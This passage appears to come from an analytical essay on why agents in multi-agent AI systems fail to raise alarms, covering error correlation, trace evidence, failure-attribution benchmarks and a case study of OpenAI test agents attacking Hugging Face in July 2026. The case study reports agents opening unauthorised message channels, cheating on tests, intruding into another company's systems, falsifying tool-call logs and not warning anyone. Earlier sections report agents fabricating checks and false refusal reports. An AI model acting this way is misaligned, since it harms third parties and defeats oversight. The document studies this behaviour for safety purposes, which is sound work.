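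That conclusion may be wrong if the agents are copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how far copies repeat each other's mistakes. They gave 15 freely available models questions that ask for a rough estimate of some quantity, and collected 2.51 million answers from teams of 2 to 30 copies that had not yet communicated. On any one question, the copies' deviations from their model's typical answer were unrelated. Across questions, the errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.906, because a model tends to get the same questions wrong in the same direction. The usual formula for the number of independent answers that *N* correlated ones are worth is

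```
N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)
```

which gives 1.1 for 30 copies. Combining the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

A 10% flag rate for payments can therefore be an average over very different cases. The table shows four ways this rate could arise and, for each, the chance that none of the 50 copies flags a randomly chosen payment.

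| How often each copy flags a bad payment | Average | No flag from 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every payment | 10% | 0.5% |
| 55% for one payment in ten, 5% for the rest | 10% | 7% |
| 91% for one payment in ten, 1% for the rest | 10% | 54% |
| 100% for one payment in ten, never for the rest | 10% | 90% |

In the last row, the other 49 copies add nothing. If an investigator takes a flag rate from a set of test cases and raises it to the power of 50, she is assuming that the first row applies. If she instead estimates the rate by rerunning an agent on p3 itself, the calculation is sound, as long as all the copies received the same text and did not communicate.

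Fortuna and Bertalanič tested small models that estimated quantities rather than raising alarms. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied a task closer to raising alarms, in which 28 models cast 174,384 votes on whether to approve or reject a case. Allowing for shared errors predicted the committees' losses better than assuming independence did (an R² of 0.967 against 0.840, where 1 is a perfect match). Using different models helps only partly. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives the general result that errors shared by all the agents limit how much they can contribute, however many there are.

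Communication makes the copies even more alike. In *Who Convinced Whom* (2026), three agents that had debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02–1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70–2.10 for agents that had reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds.

The presence of other agents may by itself change what each agent does. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) varied the size of a simulated group and found that the accuracy of some models fell, usually the most with a group of two, while a Claude model was unaffected. A rerun of agent 2 should therefore include whatever agent 2 was told about the other 49 agents.

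### What an agent writes about itself

An agent often produces text before it acts, and an investigator can ask it afterwards why it sent no flag. That text or its answer might reveal whether agent 2 recognised the problem with p3.

Companies may have little of the first kind of text. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns a Claude model's raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but for Claude 5 and later models they must request it. They also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they can send back to the model but cannot read. According to *Reasoning models*, a similar guide, OpenAI's customers can also get only a summary, and must request it. A company that had not requested summaries when p3 arrived would have no readable record of the model's reasoning.

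Even the raw text would be weak evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that a model generates its reasoning trace, so the trace is not an observation of the computation behind the output. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on something in its memory that it never mentions. The paper classes links based on stated reasons as "declared", its weakest category.

What the text includes is still more informative than what it leaves out. If agent 2 wrote "Cole is not on the register, but checking vendors is not my task", it had clearly processed the fact and most likely chose not to report it. If it wrote nothing about Cole, the investigator cannot conclude that it failed to recognise the problem, because the model or the summariser may have left this out. Treating whatever is missing from the reasoning as false would be a particularly bad use of the closed-world assumption.

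Questioning the agent afterwards starts a new run of the model. Its input is the old transcript plus a question, and the question shows that someone thinks the agent should have raised a flag. The answer may be a plausible reading of the transcript that the investigator could have made herself. Whether the model can draw on its earlier reasoning depends on the provider and the set-up. In an example in OpenAI's guide, the reasoning from each step is discarded before the next, although developers can pass it back while the model is using tools. Anthropic's system decrypts the reasoning that customers return, so the model can use it again, but several Claude models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in a reply.

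An agent's account can still suggest what to test. Suppose agent 2 says, when questioned, that it assumed agent 4 was checking vendors. The investigator can add the line "No other agent checks vendors" to agent 2's original input and rerun it. If flags rise from 2 in 100 to 40 in 100, the account has some support. If they stay at 2, she can set it aside. A rise would show that such an assumption can keep this agent silent, but not that it did so in the original run. Wang and colleagues also recommend validating agents' accounts by replay or human judgement.

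### Channels that nobody listed

Some agent systems have a map of who can contact whom, like the network maps that help Y! narrow down the possible senders. Srinivasan and colleagues specified each agent's tools and contacts in a file. In the basic version, the manager was connected to each of the eight programmers, the programmers were not connected to each other, and there were no direct messages. An investigator could see from the file that a programmer who found a fault had no messaging channel for reporting it.

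The file is not conclusive, because the nine agents shared a workspace where they could run commands, and a programmer could have left a warning in a text file there. That would count as a flag only if someone was supposed to read it. Agents with wider access can also send emails, post on websites or start further agents. Some agents have opened channels that nobody had planned, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

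This condition fails if the list omits an agent that could have sent a flag, or if an agent sent a flag through a channel outside the record. In the second case, the investigator would be trying to explain why no flag was sent when one had been. OpenTelemetry has a type of entry for the creation of an agent, which helps keep the list current if all the software uses it.

A company can make the list true by giving every agent one tool for sending flags, with fixed recipients, and blocking all other routes out. The list is then as reliable as the blocks. But an agent has no other way to raise the alarm if that tool fails or the recipients ignore its flags.

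Agents given a channel may not use it. Srinivasan and colleagues added a group chat, partly so that the programmers could report problems. The chat narrowed the gap somewhat for two of the models but did not reliably close it.

### Duties with deadlines

A network operator can state what she expected when she asks her question, but it is unfair to judge agents by an expectation stated that late. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, since developers train agents to follow instructions closely and an agent that exceeds its task can cause harm. Unless somebody had told agent 4 to question large payments, its silence about p3 may have been correct. Tracing also omits instructions by default, so a company may be unable to prove a duty it did assign.

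A duty, like any claim that something is missing, needs a deadline. The company could write its rule like this:

```
overdue(P, T)  if  payment P entered the system at time S
               and P is over 25,000
               and T is 60 minutes after S
               and agent 4 recorded no decision about P between S and T
```

If p3 entered the system at 09:10 and agent 4 had recorded nothing by 10:10, the rule derives overdue(p3, 10:10). The absence is now an event with a time and a cause, so the system can report it at once and ordinary provenance can trace it. The clock starts when the payment enters the system, not when it reaches agent 4, so the rule also catches the misconfigured inbox. The report would still come too late if the company paid Cole at 09:40, so the payment should wait for the decision. An alignment could find the same gap later by comparing the log with a plan that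 includes the decision.

It matters who has the duty. Srinivasan and colleagues tried telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and, separately, telling them to pass concerns to the manager. Neither reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, worked on three of the five models but unevenly on the other two. Only a safety lead combined with a written safety specification worked reliably on all five. These results come from one developer's models, and they measure how safe the finished program was, not how often agents spoke up. Still, they suggest that naming one responsible agent makes a missing flag less likely as well as easier to explain.

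The overdue rule works only if agent 4 records its decisions, including decisions not to send a flag. An entry for p3 might look like this:

```
09:14   agent 4   payment p3   no flag   reason: amount matches the contract
```

This would show whether agent 4 considered p3 and let it pass or never considered it, which the investigator otherwise has to infer. Tracing systems can easily store such entries. The one in *When Agentic Executions Fail* already records each guardrail decision as its own span.

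The company must first limit the number of entries. If 50 agents each record a decision on 1,000 payments a day, they create 50,000 entries, almost all of them "no flag". If only agent 4 records decisions, and only on payments over 25,000, there may be a few dozen. The company has to define in the duty which cases need a decision, since an agent declines to do countless things every minute.

The stated reason is also only the agent's own account, which may be inaccurate. An agent that must produce an entry for every payment may write "no concern" by default, and the record would then contain a decision the agent never made. Rerunning the agent on a few payments known to be bad would show whether its entries change when they should.

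Finally, asking for a decision changes the agent's behaviour. Having to state whether each payment is suspicious prompts the agent to look for problems, so it may catch more bad payments but also raise more false alarms. The record no longer shows what the agent would have done unprompted, though a company that mainly wants to stop payments like p3 may not mind.

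## What studies of agent traces find about missing actions

A company that never asked its agents to record their decisions has to look for the missing flag in ordinary traces. Most research on searching such traces is about a broader task called failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that made a run fail.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows why missing actions can be hard to locate. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing copied. The symptom is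 a missing reply, which never came because the question had gone to the wrong person. But the agent could also have checked whether Alex had received the question at any of those 81 turns, so a check was missing at each one.

### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the task along with a benchmark, Who&When, which contains logs of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs four specialists. The agents were trying to answer difficult questions, many of which needed web searches. People labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step, and a program has to find both from the log.

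*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose error makes the system fail. Step accuracy is how often a program identifies that exact step. Agent accuracy is how often it identifies the right agent, which is easier because an agent may act many times in one run.

The first step accuracies on the Who&When benchmark were poor, at 25.5% on one part and 8.8% on the other, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). Newer methods do better, though it is hard to say by how much. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts. In one variant that it tests, a language model screens the log directly. This variant named the right agent in 53% of the hand-built team's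 runs but the right step in only 19%. Those runs have a median of about 32 steps, so a random guess would be right roughly 3% of the time. The variant does much better than chance, but an investigator who relied on it would still look at the wrong step about four times out of five.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for AgentScope, a tool that turns the log into a graph of reasoning steps and actions and checks the graph for particular kinds of failure. Its accuracy ranges from 25% to 78% on the algorithm-built teams and from 22% to 34% on the hand-built one. When models were simply given the log and asked for the answer, the best one, GPT-5.1, was right 18% of the time across the paper's test sets.

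A method may earn part of its score without understanding the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* points out that a method can guess the labelled step from its position in the log. If annotators mostly chose early steps, a program that always named the second step would do fairly well without reading anything. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on a guess from position alone.

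None of this was designed for missing actions, and the format suits them badly because a label must name a step. Suppose nobody flagged payment p3, the 30,000 to Cole. If agent 2 read the payment and passed it on, the label can name that step. If the payment never reached agent 4, the trace has no step by agent 4 to name, so the label has to name a neighbouring step that did happen. Bi and colleagues make a related criticism of Who&When. They argue that it typically marks the first step where a mistake may have arisen, even though capable agents often repair early mistakes, so it can exaggerate minor errors and overlook failures such as missing information.

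AgentScope's own list of failures is more helpful here because it separates "insufficient context", where the model's input lacked something essential, from "context miss", where the model overlooked something in its history. These correspond to the first two conditions in the rule for flags, that the evidence reached the agent and that the agent recognised the problem.

A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids having to judge the cause of a failure after the fact. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. This method gives good evidence that the inserted errors caused the failures, but inserted errors may not look like natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that reveal the labels. Before running its tests,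 *BLADE* (2026), which attributes failures by checking how agents used information, removed data showing where the errors were inserted.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* examined AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones. It found that a simple classifier that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, but only because it did better on the inserted errors. The classifier did worse on the natural failures, which are the kind a company would have.

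### Finding several errors in one run

A run with a missing flag usually has other errors too. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) try to find all the errors in a run instead of a single decisive one. They use two collections of labelled traces, TRAIL and MAST. TRAIL marks the step where each error occurs, while MAST lists only the kinds of error in each run. MAST's 13 kinds include several omissions, such as failing to ask for clarification, stopping before the task is complete, and withholding information that other agents need.

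EDGE first works out from the labelled traces which kinds of error tend to precede which others. A language model, given these links, then reads a trace and lists the errors it finds. If the list includes an error that often leads to others, the model rereads the trace to look for those. In principle this helps find omissions, which leave little for a reader to notice without a reason to look for them.

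The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main tests, without and with EDGE. The middle column is the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the real errors and reports few false ones.

| Traces | Kinds of error found (F1, %) | Kind and step both right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, research questions | 33.5 → 42.1 | 13.7 → 15.3 |
| TRAIL, programming tasks | 26.7 → 39.0 | 1.4 → 2.0 |
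| MAST | 35.0 → 41.6 | Not tested |

EDGE improves the middle column by 7 to 12 points and hardly changes the last one. On the long programming traces, a model that correctly identifies what went wrong almost never also finds where it happened. Hou and colleagues explain that links between kinds of error help to detect an error but not to locate it.

The researchers also built the links from all the labelled traces, including the ones they tested on, so they repeated the test with about a fifth of the traces set aside. EDGE still raised the F1 score by 2 to 12 points. On MAST, a program that never reported an error would reach 69.5% plain accuracy, higher than any model in the main results, because most of the 13 errors are absent from most runs. A model can therefore have high accuracy on rare errors, which may include missing flags, even if it fails to detect them.

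### Writing the missing words in and running the rest again

A link between two errors may be a coincidence, so Hou and colleagues also test links by repair. For a link from error A to error B, the procedure is:

1. Take a run in which A occurred before B.
2. Have a language model rewrite the step where A first occurs, following a template for that kind of error.
3. Run the rest again, with every tool returning what it returned the first time.
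4. Have a model check that A is gone, and discard the trial if it is not.
5. Have a model check whether B still occurs.

The link passes if B is gone from more than 15% of the repaired runs.

For withheld information, the template tells the model to identify what an agent failed to pass on and why the recipient needed it, and then to rewrite the step so that it includes the information. It may not invent anything that the agent did not have. In the payments example, suppose that agent 3 keeps the register and agent 1 pays the invoices. The repair might look like this:

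```
original    agent 3:  Register loaded, 212 vendors.
repaired    agent 3:  Register loaded, 212 vendors. Cole is not among them.
```

The run then continues from agent 1's next step. If agent 1 now holds the payment, agent 3's silence affected the outcome. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues in its title for running the changed version, since a model that only reads a log can always give a plausible account of what a warning would have done.

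Judging such a repair is harder than judging a correction. If agent 3 had written that Cole was on the register, the investigator would know which sentence to change and how. A missing sentence has no fixed position, because agent 3 could have mentioned Cole at any point between reading the register and the payment, and an earlier warning would give agent 1 more time to react. MAST has no step labels, so Hou and colleagues had GPT-4o find the first step at which each error occurred. It found that step for 82% of errors overall but only 57% of cases of withheld information, the lowest rate of the 13 kinds. The rate was 96% for superficial verification, where the trace contains at least a cursory check.

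Someone also has to write the missing sentence, and in agent 2's reruns, adding a fact had a very different effect from adding an instruction. A wrong value largely determines its correction, but a missing warning could be worded in many ways, each testing something slightly different.

If all tool results are kept as they were, any change comes from the agents' reasoning. But a warning often works by prompting a new search, and the record has no result for one, so this design can make a useful warning appear useless.

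The check in step 4 is also less informative for an omission, because the repair itself added the sentence that the check finds. A successful trial shows that agent 3's message would have changed the outcome, which is what responsibility measures. Finding out why agent 3 did not send the message requires rerunning agent 3 itself.

The results on the two collections differ a lot, mainly because Hou and colleagues continued the runs in different ways. For TRAIL, they could run the real agent again with the same model. The MAST runs were recordings that could not be restarted, so GPT-4o wrote an imagined continuation.

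| | TRAIL | MAST |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the repair worked | 308 | 396 |
| Later error disappeared | 57.5% | 23% |
| Effect not observable | 9.9% | 70% |
| Links that passed | 12 of 13 | 11 of 23 |

MAST is the collection that has traces from multiple agents and a label for withheld information. Most of the MAST trials were inconclusive because the imagined continuation often did not show whether the later error would have occurred.

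Even the TRAIL figures are probably too high, because Hou and colleagues compare each repaired run with the original but not with a matching rerun that lacks the repair. A model can behave differently each time, so the later error might sometimes have disappeared without the repair, and the measure would still count the repair as the cause. A link could also pass after a single repaired run.

### When the evidence was there and nobody used it

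How often failures count as omissions depends on whether one looks at how they began or at their symptoms. Wang and colleagues recorded both for 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. Most of the failures began with something an agent did. In 40 runs an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 25 it made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never carried out. Omissions were much more common among the symptoms. Verification was absent or incomplete in 44 runs, 22 runs stopped too early, and in 12 an agent failed to ask for clarification. A run could have several symptoms. So a typical failure in this sample starts with a wrong action and continues because nobody corrects it.

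There was usually time to act before the failure became visible. The first fault came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between that fault and the visible failure was two thirds of the run's length. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained something before the failure that contradicted the error.

| What happened to the contradicting evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent had it in its input and never mentioned it | 41 |
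| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| None of these | 1 |
| The trace held no such evidence | 27 |

The second row includes a checking agent that noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. In terms of the rule for flags, the evidence had reached an agent in nearly all of the 68 runs, but the agent failed either to recognise the problem or to choose to act on it. The first row does not separate these two failures.

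An agent, tool or checking step raised a concern in 29 of the 95 runs. In 17 of these it was the agent that had made the mistake or its orchestrator, and in 9 it was a tool or checking step. Another agent noticed the problem in only 3. In 14 further runs an agent expressed doubt, for instance by asking others to verify a figure, but nobody followed it up. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, mostly by trying again or changing the plan, and no response fully removed the error. Usually the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one.

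The study's method nearly guaranteed a count of zero successful repairs. Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, and in each they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, which excludes any fault that agents had put right. Their comparison with the human labels shows that agents do repair faults. In 11 runs they placed the origin later than the labelled step, in most cases because the labelled step was a real mistake that the agents had since corrected. The 72% figure also comes only from failed runs, so it shows that those runs often contained usable evidence, but not how often agents use evidence when it is there.

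*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can address this because it includes successes. It tests single agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask first. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back.

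In 97 of the pairs, the warning appears only while the agent is working, for example when two sources turn out to conflict. In 74% of failures on these pairs, the warning had already appeared in a tool's result and the agent went ahead anyway. This fits Wang and colleagues' findings, and the set-up is cleaner because the researchers planted each warning and knew where it was. Some agents repeated the warning before going ahead. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a label saying that a document was confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content.

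Liu and colleagues also sorted the outcomes of the tasks where agents should have held back, which separates missing restraint from a missing report.

| Did the agent take the action? | Did it say that it was holding back? | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 59.9% |
| No | No | 17.8% |
| Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

Tasks that only asked for information had no action to take, so their row depends on the agent's answer. An agent in the second row does no damage, but nobody learns that there was a problem. In the payments example, such an agent would leave p3 unpaid without saying so, and the next agent to see the unpaid invoice might pay it. The last row is rare but bad for an investigator, because the agent's final message reports a refusal that never took place, and only the log of tool calls shows that the report is false.

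### Debates, larger groups and assigned roles

Groups of agents can also miss a warning by talking each other out of it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which several agents answer the same question over several rounds. The team ran 7,300 tasks on questions about medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. They analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer, along with 500 debates that ended correctly.

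| Errors in the debate | Correct debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Any failure to correct an error | 37% | 94% |

Agents made reasoning mistakes equally often in both groups, but the groups differed in whether anyone corrected them. Some of this difference is true by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not corrected its error. The figures for early agreement are more informative, since agents can agree early and be right.

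Agreeing early also made agents worse at using evidence later. After a premature agreement, they ignored a correction in 16.5% of cases, about 1.6 times as often as in comparable debates, and a tool's result in 11.6%, about 2.8 times as often. Many problems appeared in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers.

Pitre and colleagues then compared set-ups that differed in one respect, using the same questions. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often suppressed a correct answer held by a minority. In these debates, the closest equivalent to an agent raising a flag is a lone agent with the right answer, which did speak up, but the others overruled it. This belongs with the escalations that a system produced and then lost, so an investigator should search the trace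 for a flag before asking why nobody sent one.

Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect in the debates, and putting one agent in charge made answers fluctuate less without reducing failures. Naming a safety lead helped some of the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, but that lead could change what the others had written, whereas a debater with a role still answers the same question as everyone else. Access to evidence helped most in the debates. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting agents search for documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

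Like the tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, the debates measured the final result, not whether any agent reported a problem. To measure reporting, an experimenter would have to plant a fault, give every agent a way to report it, and count the reports while varying the size of the group and which agents have the duty to report. The experimenter would also need runs without a fault, because otherwise a team whose agents all report everything would get a perfect score.

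### Who decided what went wrong

All these figures rest on somebody's judgement of what an agent did or should have done, and often that somebody was a language model.

| Study | Who made the labels | How people checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | People | People verified the agent and step for each run |
| Hou and colleagues, errors in MAST placed at a step | GPT-4o | Not fully checked |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude, one copy per run | Comparison with Who&When's human labels |
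| Pitre and colleagues | GPT-5.4-nano | Three people labelled 200 debates |
| Liu and colleagues | A check of the tool log, plus GPT-5.4 | Three people rated the design of 100 pairs of tasks |

The labels for the debates have the best support. The three people who labelled them agreed fairly well, sharing 82% of the labels that any of them used for the broad categories and 73% for the detailed ones. The automatic labels matched the three people's agreed labels with F1 scores of 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the detailed ones. When people described the errors in their own words before seeing the categories, the categories covered most of what they described.

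In the study of 95 runs, Claude's choice of the first fault matched the human label in 40 of the 88 runs that had one, and was within a step of it in 52. Claude and the human labelers were identifying slightly different things, since an error can enter a plan well before the step that acts on it, so neither a match nor a mismatch is strong evidence about Claude's accuracy. Wang and colleagues have no measure of agreement between people, and nobody checked the figure that matters most here, the 72% with unused evidence. A reader who knows that a run failed will find it easier to see which remark should have revealed the error than the agent did at the time.

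In AgentAbstain, the three people rated between 94% and 98% of the sampled pairs as well designed. This is evidence that the tasks are sound, but not that the judge scored the answers correctly. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the 17 models tested. The log check limits the effect of the judge's errors on tasks with a real action, because the judge alone cannot get a completed bank transfer scored as a refusal.

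Human labels have problems too. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in Who&When crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25. The agents never corrected that answer because they had already stopped running.

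Annotators can agree well about steps that appear in a trace. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that annotators of another collection, AgentProcessBench, agreed on 89.1% of their labels when they marked 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. To label an omission, annotators must also agree that a step should have been there and who should have taken it.

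## A test case: the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and none told a person. Most studies of agent traces have to infer missing actions from labels made for another purpose, but in this case independent investigators searched the record for a warning to a person.

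The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a known weakness in a program to obtain a secret piece of data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. It had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

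The agents wrongly believed that a program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. So they wanted to know how the scoring worked, and many hoped to find out from private data at Hugging Face. One agent found a way in on 11 July, and within a day agents had administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure. Early on 12 July many of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

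Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% soon joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them free use of its models but did not pay them. It could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they point out in the text.

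### What the agents wrote about telling a person

Wijk and colleagues had a model search all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a person to the attack or the cheating, or considered doing so. The model returned ten passages, of which between three and six were real cases. None of those agents went on to alert anybody. So at most about one agent in 200 wrote anything about telling a person.

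The few agents that considered reporting gave different reasons for dropping the idea. One found exposed credentials and considered reporting them, but decided that this was not its task. Another, looking at material from the break-in, wrote "We can notify? No user." and decided only to leave the secrets alone. A third concluded that it should stop using somebody else's data but had no way to report the matter outside. Agents that gave this reason did not look for a way to report it.

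Some agents treated the board as the authority. One saw a private key, probably exposed by another agent, in some logs and posted a call for urgent containment on the board. A flag has to reach someone with the authority to act, but many of the board's readers were helping with the attack, so the post could not serve as a flag.

In all four examples, a particular leaked secret or piece of data prompted the thought. None was prompted by the fact that hundreds of agents were breaking into a company, although about 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack by the afternoon of 11 July. Four examples are too few to establish a pattern, and a model picked them, but they suggest that agents may more readily think to report a leaked password than their own group's conduct.

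### The record and its gaps

The investigators worked from the transcripts, which include the models' raw reasoning, and from a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had cut up to share, and about 63,000 were messages. This record is much better than most for questions about what an agent recognised, because an ordinary company would not have the raw reasoning.

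To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and had a model look for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent for six more. They conclude that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Some of the rest disappeared when the system reset agents' working environments, and some transcripts stop early. The check was useful because an earlier set of 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the messages about the attack.

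OpenAI selected the larger set by searching for use of the board, so it is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of other agents. One of them could have noticed something wrong and reported it without writing to the board.

The transcripts did not show when each action took place. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the times from moments when an agent saw a clock, for instance in the output of a command, and estimated the times in between. In a check against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the check favoured stretches with many clock readings, and the worst estimate was nine hours off. Such errors hardly matter for the claim that nobody raised an alarm all week. They would matter for a claim that an agent kept quiet after reading a certain message, because the investigator may not know the order of events in a stretch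 with few clock readings.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified some records of their tool calls, always in small and obvious ways as far as the investigators could tell. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no such attempt that the company observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. The falsified entries probably don't matter for explaining the missing warning, since the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and had no reason to hide a message to a person.

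The weakest part of the evidence is its reliance on a model to read the transcripts. The investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. It overlooked a large amount of data in one analysis and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. Its summaries often favored the agent they described. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but say they might have missed it.

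The count of three to six is therefore probably too low. A similar search for falsified records missed some that the investigators already knew about. The finding that no agent warned anybody is firmer because it can be checked with the people who would have received a warning. OpenAI says it discovered the attack through alerts from its monitoring tool and exchanges with Hugging Face, and mentions no message from an agent. So the first of the five conditions, a complete record, holds well enough for the claim that no agent warned anybody, and less well for the claim that hardly any agent thought of doing so.

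### The other four conditions

The earlier rule for a flag had four parts: evidence, recognition, a channel and a choice. This case needs a fifth because most agents seem never to have considered giving a warning.

| Condition for a warning | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Evidence reached the agent | Yes, for agents that read the board during the attack |
| The agent recognised a problem | Often, in the 10 to 30 transcripts that a model checked for this |
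| The agent thought of telling a person | 3 to 6 agents |
| The agent had a channel | No official one; some improvised ones |
| The agent chose to report | None |

The agents' own words support the second row. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

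If the table is right, over 99% of the agents dropped out at the third row because they never thought of warning anyone. A method that reports only the first failure would name that row, and the reader might conclude that the missing channel was unimportant. But an agent that had thought of warning someone would still have lacked a channel, and "no user" was one of the reasons agents gave. A reporting tool might have removed both obstacles, since seeing it in the instructions would give an agent a reason to think of using it, but we can't confirm this from the record. The third row also rests on what agents wrote, and an agent may have considered a warning without writing so.

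The agents could have acted differently on the same inputs, and nobody can measure how often they would have. That would require rerunning the model, but about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The number of agents partly makes up for the missing reruns. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of warning somebody, the chance that none did would be about 5%. But nearly all the agents were copies of one model and were reading each other's messages, so their silences count as far fewer than 1,200 independent observations, though they do show that the silence of any one agent was not bad luck.

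OpenAI has made one comparison of the kind a rerun allows. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of the baseline when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's coding customers get. This is good evidence that the set-up affects whether agents break in. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The test measured only break-ins, so it also does not show whether more agents would have told a person.

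**The list of senders and channels** was wrong from the start because the agents were supposed to have no way to communicate. They used the board, other corners of the package store, outside file-sharing services and Hugging Face itself. Any agent that read the board could have sent a warning. The agents had no assigned contact, but some had a possible way to reach people, because they were sending requests for access to private datasets, which the owners presumably read.

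One agent found working email credentials on a server that agents had hijacked. It considered sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent, apparently the one that had found the way into Hugging Face, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied. The agents therefore had a way to email people, but in this exchange they considered using it only to obtain data.

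**A duty with a deadline** existed for staying out of the attack but not for reporting it. The instructions told each agent to use the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail, so joining the attack broke a rule that OpenAI had stated beforehand. As Wijk and colleagues describe them, the instructions did not require agents to report what other agents were doing, so the agent that decided reporting was "not its task" was right. The expectation that somebody should have spoken up arose only afterward.

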